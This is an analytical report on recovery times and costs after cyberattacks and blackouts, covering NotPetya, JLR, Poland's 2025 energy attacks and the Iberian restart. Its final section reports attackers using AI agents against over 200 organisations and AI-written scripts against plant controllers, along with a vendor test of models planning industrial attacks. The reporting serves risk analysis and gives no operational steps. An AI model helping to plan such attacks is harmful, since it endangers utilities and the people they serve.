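The 7 days of office work do not add to the total, because the server team works at the same time and finishes later. If the operator hires enough people to halve the office work, recovery still takes 24 days. Halving the server work, from 9 days to 4.5, saves only 2 days, because the office work then takes longer and the total becomes 4 + 6 + 7 + 5 = 22. Halving the identity work saves the full 3 days.

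The result depends on having two teams. If the same engineers must rebuild the servers and then the office machines, those steps take 16 days together and the total rises to 31. Halving the office work would then save 3.5 days. The HSE, which needed the same few experts in many places at once, was closer to this case than Maersk, which could set thousands of people to work on laptops while its specialists rebuilt the applications.

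Anyone who argues that AI lengthens recovery therefore has to show which step becomes slower and that other work was waiting for it. The same test applies to claims about new recovery tools. A product that reinstalls laptops twice as fast would have helped Maersk a great deal in July 2017 but done little for the HSE in August 2021, when the remaining work was on applications.

### Nine ways for recovery to fail

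Chiu reviewed how this sequence goes wrong in factories, using academic papers, official guidance, company statements and accounts of incidents. Database searches produced 2,307 academic records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, Chiu kept 342 as core evidence and 427 as background, then added 28 documents from governments, companies and other sources. Chiu listed nine types of failure, including each only if a checked source supported it and other sources also suggested it.

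| Chiu's name for the failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Dependency blindness | Staff restore systems one by one and miss something that production also needs |
| Backup over-trust | Staff restore the newest copy without checking that it is clean |
| Identity trust collapse | Nobody can rely on the accounts and passwords any more |
| No proof of recovery | Staff cannot show that a restored system is clean and correctly set up |
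| Unsafe OT reconnection | Systems rejoin the machinery before anyone has checked the effect on it |
| Segmentation assumption failure | Staff assume, wrongly, that a barrier between two networks held |
| Capability mismatch | The servers work, but the plant still cannot make, inspect or ship its product |
| Unmanaged degraded operation | Manual or partial running goes on without clear limits or safety rules |
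| Supplier dependency failure | The plant is ready, but a supplier, customer or haulier cannot work with it |

The HSE had several of these problems, though it is not a factory. It did not know which applications depended on which, it reconnected a system that nobody had cleared, and it still had not restored some applications after decrypting all its servers.

The list does not show which failures are common or which cause the longest delays. Chiu counted how many sources supported each failure, but one that many authors discuss may still be rare. Chiu worked alone, so nobody independently repeated the sorting, and read only some of the sources in full, mainly those behind the strongest claims. The review's sources, like most public accounts of cyberattacks, also cover large companies more than small ones, so small operators may fail in other ways.

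Chiu defines "Minimum Viable Factory Recovery" as the smallest set of trusted systems, people, procedures and suppliers with which a plant can safely resume limited but valid production. The plant first chooses a narrow job, such as making one group of products on one production cell for 48 hours. Everything the job depends on must pass four tests: it works, staff trust it, evidence supports that trust, and those responsible for safety have approved its use. If anything fails a test, the plant must replace it with an approved workaround, choose a smaller job or wait.

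In Chiu's illustrative example, the quickest plan restores the newest backup and reuses the old passwords. It fails the tests because the backup may contain the intruder's software and the intruder may have stolen the passwords. The plan that passes uses an older backup that staff have checked, new passwords for a few operators, one isolated connection to the machinery and manual confirmation from suppliers. This plan delays the restart, but the plant can defend the decision. Chiu invented these outcomes and has not tried the method in a plant or an exercise.

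The same idea applies to the 24-day schedule. Suppose a limited service needs only 3 days of server work and 2 days of checks. Customers could have it on day 15, after 4 + 6 + 3 + 2 days, instead of day 24. Full recovery would come no sooner, and perhaps a little later, because some engineers would be busy running the limited service. The limited service would still wait ten days for the investigation and the identity system.

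## What if equipment is damaged or a power grid must be restarted?

The operator in the 24-day schedule had only computers to repair. Engineers can copy the same software onto thousands of machines, but if an attack also damages equipment, someone has to find, deliver, install and test a replacement for each broken item. A total blackout makes recovery harder still, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Cyberattacks have seldom done much physical damage and have not yet blacked out a whole country, so much of the evidence comes from manufacturers' waiting lists and from the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was not caused by an attack.

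### Waiting for equipment

Repair time depends first on whether anyone has a spare that fits. If so, the operator needs only delivery, a crew and some tests. Otherwise, it joins a manufacturer's queue. For small devices such as controllers, the stock of spares and the time for site visits probably matter most. Suppose an attack damages controllers at 30 unstaffed sites, and a crew needs two days to repair and test each one. Two crews would take 30 days and six crews would take 10, as long as they had the parts. Parts may be hard to get because many control-system components are custom-built and have no off-the-shelf substitute, as the engineer Joe Weiss points out in Control Global's *What would a cyber attack mean to control system recovery*.

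Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to customers, are much harder to replace. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that manufacturers make an average of about 1.3 transformers per design. Few American companies make large transformers, and the largest weigh about 400 tons, so they are difficult to move.

Waiting times have also grown. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president, puts the wait for a new transformer at two to four years, up from months as recently as 2020. One American factory quoted five years. The most recent averages, from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, are 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid,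 according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* reports that both waits had shortened slightly since the previous quarter, and that the wait for the smaller transformers that serve streets and neighbourhoods had fallen to about 30 weeks.

These are waits for ordinary orders, and 128 weeks is about two and a half years. If the operator in the 24-day schedule also lost a transformer and had no spare, its full recovery would take about 900 days, and restoring its computers faster would not shorten that. Its customers would probably get power back much sooner, because engineers can often send power by another route or move a transformer from a less important site, though this leaves the grid with less in reserve.

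Utilities can also share spares, but large transformers average only 1.3 units per design, so most have no identical counterpart and a neighbour's spare may not fit. A shared pool can also run out. If it holds two suitable spares and three utilities need one, the third has to join the queue. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares.

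Power can return quickly even after heavy damage. Stockton (2016), in *Superstorm Sandy*, reports that within two weeks of the hurricane, utilities had restored power to 99% of the customers who could receive it, although the storm had damaged substations, transmission lines and many other parts of the grid. Eighty utilities sent help, and their crews could start work at once because restringing a line is much the same everywhere. Stockton expects less such help after a cyberattack, because control systems differ between utilities and repairing them takes people who know the particular system. A utility that fears it will be attacked next may also keep its experts at home.

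### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck several Polish energy sites at once, aiming to destroy equipment and data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team, says the grid operator lost its connection to more than 30 wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also tried to wipe data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but its security software blocked the attempt and the plant kept supplying heat.

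The attackers did more damage at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents, in an attack that CERT Polska did not describe publicly until August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attack stopped a steam turbine and briefly interrupted production. Staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded the controllers' programs from stored copies. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

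Reloading the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, much as early rebuilding in Ireland had destroyed evidence. The staff had no reason to protect the logs, because maintenance was under way and the plant first assumed that the contractors had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. Its investigation took more than three months, so the turbine would have stood idle until spring if the plant had waited for the result before restarting.

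### How engineers restart a grid

Some power stations, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines, can start without outside electricity, which engineers call a black start. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft from the company that operates Britain's electricity system, sets out the stages of restarting the grid this way. The self-starting plants energise nearby lines to form "power islands", small grids that run separately from one another. Engineers then reconnect customers in blocks. Other power stations join as power reaches them, so engineers can reconnect larger blocks. Finally, engineers link the islands into regional grids and then a national one.

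Engineers cannot reconnect everyone at once, because generation has to match demand at every moment. If they reconnect too large a block of customers to an island, a section of the grid running on its own, its frequency falls and it may collapse, forcing them to start again. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more aggressive steps shorten the outage but may disturb the grid more than it can withstand.

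NESO estimates that reconnecting a block every ten minutes throughout the country would cut restoration times by about 33%. Its model assumes that one block in 20 fails to reconnect, and NESO estimates that reducing this to one in 100 would cut the time needed to restore 60% of demand by 24%. The pace of reconnection depends partly on whether staff can switch equipment remotely or have to do it by hand.

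By 31 December 2026, Britain must be able to restore 60% of electricity demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. These are minimum standards, so an actual restart could be quicker.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the collapse to a combination of technical problems, including poor voltage control. The restart is a useful benchmark because the engineers could trust their control systems.

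Most of the times below come from an early chronology by ENTSO-E (2025). The Spanish demand figures come from *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) and from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Local time | Time since collapse | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France is live |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link from Morocco is live |
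| 16:11 | 3 h 38 min | First self-starting plant in Portugal is running |
| 17:26 | 4 h 53 min | Second self-starting plant in Portugal is running |
| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | First line between Spain and Portugal is live |
| 23:00 | 10 h 27 min | About 51% of Spanish demand is back |
| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |
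| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

The times usually given for this restart, 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain, are for restoring the high-voltage grid. The last Spanish customers got power back about three hours later. If demand was constant and service returned at a steady rate between the reported points, Spain lost about 9.8 hours of normal consumption, or roughly 245 gigawatt-hours, most of it before 23:00.

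Spain and Portugal restarted their grids differently, according to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Spain began with power from France and Morocco, then added its own black starts, in which plants restart without outside power. Portugal began with two plants capable of black starts, one gas and one hydroelectric, and got help from Spain later. Both Portuguese plants failed on their first attempts, so Portugal had no island (a separately powered section of the grid) running until more than three and a half hours after the collapse. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, lists black-start capability and testing among the areas for improvement.

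Spain's grid was not back to normal when power was restored, even though operators could trust their controls. Linnert and colleagues found that the country's four running nuclear units had shut down safely and took no part in the restart, so gas plants had to raise their output from about 5 to 12 gigawatts. At noon the next day, solar farms were delivering only about half of what forecasters had expected.

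Spain's engineers didn't have to wait for the investigation before restoring power after the blackout. Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack early on, although a Spanish court opened an inquiry into the possibility the day after the blackout. The Government of Spain (2025) took 49 days to publish its findings. More than 75 people worked on the cybersecurity part, and they found no evidence that an attack had caused the blackout.

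### Restarting without trusted controls

An actual attack could have made the restart harder, for example by disabling the grid's central control systems. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, asked eight American grid organisations how they would restart after a blackout without those systems. All eight said they could still do it. They would send staff to substations to operate switches and read instruments, and their self-starting plants did not depend on the central systems. But they expected the work to take longer and need more people, especially in the later stages, when many people have to coordinate by phone or radio. FERC recommended that operators plan for extra staff, backup communications and longer-lasting backup power at priority sites.

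The organisations also said they might keep restored areas separate until they knew the cause would not recur. This would protect each area from failures in the others but prevent them from sharing power. In 2025 the first reconnected line from Spain sped up Portugal's restart. If Portugal's engineers had suspected that an intruder was still in the Spanish control systems, they might have waited before using the line.

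FERC's findings may be optimistic, because its team chose organisations that it regarded as competent and that had experience of blackouts or severe weather. These organisations had also never needed most of the plans they described. In the Control Global article, Weiss quotes Ray Parks, formerly of Sandia National Laboratories, who said that every power plant and refinery he had assessed claimed to have a plan for manual operation. After a few questions, Parks found each plan was "a sham".

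### The warnings of 6 to 18 months

Weiss's spring 2016 article is also a source for an old warning that recovery from a cyberattack could take 6 to 18 months. According to Weiss's second-hand account, the US Department of Homeland Security said at a briefing that full recovery could take six months if no major equipment was damaged, but that replacing damaged equipment alone could take 9 to 18 months. The 6-to-18-month range therefore combines two estimates that rest on different assumptions.

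The six-month estimate is not far from actual recovery times. Weiss wrote that Ukraine was still operating its grid manually more than four months after the 2015 attack, and that an American utility took about four months to recover from an attack that disabled its control system. The Irish health service's rebuild took 130 days. But the estimate was for full recovery. Ukrainian customers had their power back within six hours, and a six-month blackout would be about 700 times as long.

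The 9-to-18-month estimate remains untested. Weiss said the Ukrainian attack did no major equipment damage, and the Polish attacks did not leave customers waiting for a large machine. The estimate may also be out of date, since 128 weeks is about 29 months. But an outage would last that long only if engineers could not find a spare or another route for the power.

None of the attacks on power companies described so far kept customers without electricity for even a day, which makes a blackout of many months look unlikely. But these attacks are weaker evidence about what would happen in a war. Stockton expected hostile states to keep their most disruptive cyber weapons in reserve, so past attacks may not show the worst those states could do.

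## What does a longer outage cost?

A utility that waits two and a half years for a transformer pays for the machine once, but an outage costs money every day that it lasts. In the simplest form,

C = F + c × T,

where C is the total cost, F is the part that stays the same however long the outage lasts, c is the cost of one day and T is the number of days. The daily cost includes lost output, emergency care and the wages of suppliers' staff who have nothing to do. F covers most of the investigation, the new systems and the legal claims. A company with 1,000 ruined servers has to replace them whether its factory stands still for one week or five.

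A longer outage raises the total cost by a larger percentage when the daily cost is high relative to the fixed cost, F. Suppose F is £30 million and each day costs £2 million. A ten-day outage then costs £50 million and a twenty-day outage costs £70 million, which is 40% more. If each day cost £10 million, the same ten extra days would raise the total from £130 million to £230 million, or 77% more.

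The formula is only a first approximation. Some daily costs continue after the service returns, as they did for the invented water company, whose crews worked extra shifts until July. An operator can also spend more on F to shorten T, as Maersk did when it brought in thousands of outsiders for its rebuild.

### NotPetya's victims and their customers

NotPetya, the wiper that destroyed most of Maersk's computers in 2017, hit several other large companies on the same day, and many of them had to tell investors what it cost. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles and identified eight listed firms that were hit (*Pirates without Borders*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report).

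| Firm | Reported cost | What the firm counted or said |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Lost revenue at its TNT Express business, and repairs |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, IT restoration and extraordinary costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and IT restoration, the rest lost sales |
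| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | About 1% of annual sales |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million for restoration |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Outside experts, promotions and use of other factories |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Cost before insurance |

Only Mondelez and Nuance separated the two kinds of cost. Lost sales made up 53% of the total at Mondelez and 74% at Nuance. Both shares probably overstate the daily part of the cost, because a company that sells less also spends less on materials. Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales were delayed until the next quarter, which costs much less than losing them.

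The eight firms' costs total about $1.8 billion. This excludes every company in Ukraine, the country the attackers were targeting, as well as hospitals, government agencies and other private firms elsewhere.

Crosignani and colleagues then compared 233 companies that bought from the eight with firms of similar size, in the same industry and country, that did not buy from them. Profits in the two groups had followed similar paths before the attack. Afterwards, the customers' operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other group. At that rate, a firm with $1 billion in assets and an expected profit of $50 million would earn about $37 million instead.

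The study estimated the customers' combined loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight firms lost, and described this as conservative. The multiple is rough. Judging by the study's averages, $7.3 billion is about 1.3% of the customers' yearly profits, but the measured fall is about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. If every customer, including the very largest, had lost a quarter of its profit, the total would be more than $100 billion. The largest customers probably lost proportionally less than the small ones, but the study's average does not show how much less.

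Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, and those with five or more lost nothing measurable. The damage did not spread to the customers' own customers, and the victims' suppliers showed no significant loss.

### Change Healthcare and hospitals

In early 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims and payments for American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. UnitedHealth put its costs from the attack that year at $3.1 billion, including $2.2 billion for direct response, according to Zacks, an investors' website. Response was about 70% of the total, a larger share than restoration had been at Mondelez or Nuance. Some of the response spending must have grown with the length of the disruption, so fixed costs were a smaller share than that.

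UnitedHealth's annual profit fell by 36% to $14.4 billion, but CBS News attributes this only partly to the attack. The $3.1 billion covers only the owner's costs. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes the company as a single point of failure whose outage directly harmed hundreds of care providers and inconvenienced thousands more. Providers who could not send claims still had to pay their staff. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) recounts that the government's Medicare and Medicaid agency paid doctors early to ease the shortage of cash. An early payment can prevent a late claim from closing a practice, though it does not add to a doctor's income.

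*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one hospital system to disruption at nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. The attacked system's accounts would not include the cost of that disruption.

Estimates for a single hospital are often simple daily rates. *Economic Impact of a Hospital Cyberattack in a National Health System* covers six incidents in Portuguese public hospitals between 2017 and 2022. Public information on what had stopped, and for how long, was so scarce that the researchers invented a scenario. They assumed that a hospital serving about 350,000 people, with outpatient appointments worth €22.7 million a year, postponed half of them. Over 250 working days, that is about €45,400 a day. The rate is the same on the first day and the thirtieth because the researchers divided a yearly total.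 It also does not account for patients whose illness worsened while they waited.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The 2025 shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) has an unusually detailed public cost estimate. The method would work for other operators, although JLR's customers could wait in a way that a hospital's patients cannot. After an attack in late August, JLR shut down its systems worldwide and stopped production. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent British non-profit, grades cyber events by their cost and the number of people affected. In October it estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

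The CMC assumed about five weeks without production and a loss of £108 million a week, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. The weekly figure combines the profit on cars JLR did not make with overheads it still had to pay. BusinessCloud reported that JLR was losing about 5,000 cars a week, so the loss was roughly £21,600 a car. Five weeks at that rate comes to £540 million. The CMC added £50 million to £150 million for the response and the IT rebuild, depending on whether the attack had reached the OT.

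It then estimated losses at suppliers, dealers and businesses near the plants. More than half of the £1.9 billion fell on JLR itself, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. That leaves less than £950 million for the 5,000 or so other organisations affected, or under £190,000 each on average. Losses varied widely, however. Nearly 1,000 of these organisations supplied JLR directly, and some suppliers reportedly took out personal loans to stay in business.

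JLR's own share, more than £950 million, also exceeds the combined cost of the stoppage (£540 million) and the rebuild (at most £150 million) by at least £260 million. Most of that difference presumably comes from the restart, when the factories were running below their normal rate. The CMC assumed that the restart would last until early January 2026, according to BusinessCloud.

JLR's later accounts allow a partial check of the CMC's estimate. Manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October, and JLR (2026) said that production was back to normal by mid-November, about seven weeks earlier than the CMC had assumed. This suggests that the CMC's estimate for the restart was too high. JLR (2025) reported £196 million of cyber costs for July to September, and its next quarterly results added £64 million. The £260 million total is well above the CMC's upper figure of £150 million for the response,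 though JLR may have included costs that the CMC counted elsewhere.

JLR's profits are a poor guide to the cost of the attack. JLR (2026) reported a profit before tax and exceptional items of £14 million for the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion. The company blamed the stoppage, but also American tariffs, a difficult market in China and the planned end of its older Jaguar models.

Lopez and Nkameni describe a simpler method, which Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2018 for failures of computing services. It values a lost day at 1/365 of a company's annual turnover. JLR's turnover in the year before the attack was about £29 billion, so this method gives roughly £555 million a week, five times the CMC's figure. Part of the gap arises because JLR's turnover is worldwide and the CMC counted only British losses. More of it arises because JLR saved money by not buying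 parts while its factories were closed, though its suppliers lost those sales.

The NotPetya study found no significant loss among suppliers, but JLR's suppliers suffered badly. The study covered mostly large listed companies, which could often sell to other customers, unlike a small firm that makes one part for one car maker.

JLR introduced a £500 million scheme to help its suppliers by paying them when it scheduled production, rather than later. The British government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. The CMC assumed that JLR would never draw on the loan, and it had not by the end of March 2026. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the CMC's technical committee, still called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for giving it, according to SC Media UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout*.

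### When the cost of a day changes

The CMC uses the same figure of £108 million for every week of the stoppage. On that estimate, a ten-week shutdown would cost JLR twice as much as a five-week one, but there are good reasons to expect it to cost more than that.

A factory can make up the output it loses in a short stoppage, but not all of what it loses in a long one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* reported industry discussions that JLR might add shifts to run at 120% of its previous output for three months. At 5,000 cars a week, that is 1,000 extra cars a week, or about 13,000 in all. Those extra shifts could have recovered everything lost in a two-week stoppage, but only about half of the 25,000 cars JLR lost in five weeks, and about a quarter of the 50,000 it would have lost in ten.

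Cash is another buffer that runs out. Customers of the firms hit by NotPetya avoided cutting jobs or investment by spending some of their liquid assets and drawing on bank credit lines at higher interest rates. Crosignani and colleagues point out that the shock was temporary and came while the economy was growing. A longer stoppage, or one during a recession, might have left some of these customers unable to borrow more.

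People who depend on public services may have even less to fall back on. Ransomware halted most of the work of Hackney Council, a London local authority, in October 2020. *It's more than just money* (Pattnaik, Nurse and colleagues, 2023) found that some residents waited for benefit payments and could not buy essential items, and that the effects worsened over as long as two years. The council's recovery bill was nearly £12 million, excluding residents' losses from the delays.

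Adaptation reduces the cost of a longer outage. Maersk handled about 80% of its usual volume during its ten-day rebuild, largely by hand, so a day in the second week probably cost less than the first day did. Customers of NotPetya's victims found other suppliers, and within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms had. JLR used the idle time to develop and test its electric cars.

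But when customers adapt, their suppliers can lose business. By 2018, the customers were more likely to have ended their relationships with the suppliers that NotPetya had hit. Such losses begin after the outage and may last for years, so the $1.8 billion probably excludes most of them.

These cases support both patterns but do not show when one replaces the other. Companies publish their accounts by quarter, which is too coarse to show whether the third week of an outage cost more than the first. An operator's best guide is probably a list of its customers' buffers and how many days each would last.

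### The price of a power cut

Economists usually estimate the cost of a blackout by multiplying the electricity that customers did not receive by the value of lost load, which is the average amount customers would pay to avoid losing one unit. This value is normally many times the price of a unit on the bill, because a shop without power also loses sales and frozen food.

Researchers estimate the cost of an outage by asking customers what they would pay to avoid one, or what compensation they would accept. They also look at what firms spend on backup generators, or divide the value of an economy's output by the electricity it uses. The estimates differ, partly because the value of power depends on who loses it and when. An hour without power on a winter evening is worse than an hour at 3 a.m., and a hospital loses more than a holiday home.

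The April 2025 blackout cost Spain roughly 245 gigawatt-hours of normal consumption. At an illustrative value of €10,000 per megawatt-hour, the cost would be

245,000 × €10,000 = €2.45 billion.

The calculation assigns the same cost to every lost megawatt-hour, so it works best for outages like those covered by customer surveys, which are mostly short. A household might accept a few euros for an hour without light, but that amount is a poor guide to the cost of the tenth day, when the water pumps may have stopped and the pharmacy may be shut.

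*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the power grid in the north-eastern United States. According to Insurance Journal's summary, the attack would cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These totals include damaged equipment, lost sales at power companies and other businesses, and disruption to supply chains. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion, or $71.1 billion in the extreme version, leaving more than 90% of the loss uninsured.

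Duration matters a great deal in this scenario, which assumed that power returned to some areas within a day and to others only after weeks. The lower total comes to about $2,600 for each person affected, or roughly 17 days of average American output per person at the time. The extreme total is nearly $11,000 each, or about ten weeks of output. An outage of a few weeks can cost as much as the extreme total only if losses continue after the power is back or spread well beyond the blackout area.

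Lloyd's presented the scenario as improbable but technically possible, to test whether insurers could survive it. In 2026, Lopez and Nkameni made a similar case for modelling, because insurers have seen too few cyber catastrophes to work from past claims. The blackouts in Ukraine and Spain fell far short of the scenario, but they did not test its main assumption, that attackers had destroyed generators. Lloyd's assumed recovery would take weeks, but with today's waits for large equipment, it could take longer in areas with no spare and no other route for the power.

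## Does AI lengthen recovery by letting attackers hit more targets at once?

In the Lloyd's scenario, one group of attackers does enough damage to black out 15 states. AI could make it easier to attack enough sites to do this, and there is fairly strong evidence that it already helps attackers reach more organisations in less time. But more attacks lengthen recovery only if they stop services that operators cannot restore with their own staff, and those operators need help faster than repair crews can provide it.

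### More targets in less time

The clearest case is an October 2026 espionage campaign reported in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* (Sabin, 2026). CrowdStrike traced it to a group based in China, which used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. A human operator supervised the agents and stepped in to steer them. CrowdStrike said that such tools allow "a small team to pursue a wider target set" than it could by hand.

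The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group had been active inside only nine of the 200 targets. The group wanted information, so it had no reason to interrupt anyone's service. The total also doesn't show how much AI helped, since the same team could probably have attacked some of the targets without it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike tried the tool himself and told Sabin that he did not think a human could match its speed and scale, but that such tools still need weaknesses to exploit.

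Attackers have also used AI against infrastructure. In August 2026 five US agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned that attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts (short programs) at controllers in water, energy, food, chemical and manufacturing plants. The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, according to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*. Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, thought it was the first CISA advisory to describe attackers using AI scripts against OT. But the warning was about preparation for attacks rather than outages. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring systems and building their abilities for later use, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

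Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It also thought it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. A single attack would fulfil that forecast, so it gives little idea of how many operators might need help in the same week. The agency's chief, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software makers were finding and fixing far more of them.

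Frenos, a company that sells security testing for OT, tested how well AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems. It gave ten models information about possible targets and made 2,520 attempts to get a complete plan out of them. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these results:

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a working plan |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
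| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model that anyone can download | 36.2% |
| Best American model that anyone can download | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether attackers have access to the best three. Frenos also benefits commercially if operators are worried. The test covered only planning, and a plan that works on paper may fail at a real plant. However, Frenos guided the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better setup could have raised their scores.

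Attackers could hit many sites at once before they had AI assistance. In 2015 they struck three Ukrainian power companies within about 30 minutes, and the Polish attacks of December 2025 cut the grid operator's connection to more than 30 wind and solar farms. In early November 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery shops in one night, spoiling food. Sabin found no clear evidence that those attackers had used AI.

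### SaferAI's estimates of the uplift

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on AI uplift. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, one of which covers the disruption of infrastructure. Each model combines four factors:

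harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose that ten groups each make six attempts a year, that 5% of the attempts succeed and that each success does £2 million of damage. Three attacks succeed and the harm is £6 million a year. Now suppose that AI brings in two more groups, increases attempts from six to nine, raises the success rate to 8% and raises the damage to £2.2 million. The number of successful attacks is then

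12 × 9 × 0.08 = 8.64,

and the harm is about £19 million. No factor rose by more than 60%, but the harm more than tripled.

To set a baseline, Murray and colleagues estimated the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases, reports on current threats and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change with AI of a given skill, measured by its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two standard sets of hacking tasks. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Asking human experts about every model would have taken much longer, so the researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

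The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues concluded that AI helps attackers carry out both more attacks and more effective ones.

The estimates of quantity are the least reliable. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts gave similar answers to the humans on the chance of success, but often predicted much less uplift in these three quantities. The number of attackers and attempts largely determines how many operators need help in the same week. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

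The benchmark scores behind the seven-in-nine result are also out of date, since they measure the AI of 2025. In December 2026 the NCSC, which advises Britain on cyber threats, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Murray and colleagues also estimated the harm from AI that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks. Those totals were significantly higher and are probably the better guide now. But once AI can do every task in a benchmark, its score cannot rise, so measuring later progress would require harder tests.

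A formula like this also ignores how recovery from one attack can depend on others. It multiplies the number of successful attacks by the average damage from one, but when operators share repair crews, that damage depends on how many other operators are down at the time.

### How a queue forms

Suppose that a region has five repair crews and that a crew needs two days to restore a site, such as a town's water plant. If attackers stop one site, it is working again after two days. If they stop 30 sites on the same morning, the crews restore five every two days. The first five towns wait two days, the next five wait four, and the last five wait 12. The average wait is

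(2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12) ÷ 6 = 7 days.

Each repair still takes two days, so the average town spends the other five waiting for a crew to arrive.

With n sites, m crews and d days for each repair, the average wait is

d × (n/m + 1) ÷ 2,

provided that the sites divide evenly among the crews. The total loss of service is n times the average wait, so it grows faster than the number of attacks. Suppose the attackers could have stopped only ten sites without AI. The average wait would have been three days and the total loss 30 site-days. With 30 sites, the loss is 210 site-days. Three times as many attacks have caused seven times the loss, although no single repair has become any harder.

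If 24 of the 30 towns can run their plants by hand, only six need a crew to restore water. Five get it back after two days and the sixth after four, an average of 2.3 days. The total loss falls from 210 site-days to 14, ignoring any brief interruption while the other 24 switch over.

The crews still have 30 sites to repair and finish the last one on day 12, as before. The 24 towns running by hand wait an average of 8.2 days for working computers. Manual operation has shortened the service outage but not the time to full recovery.

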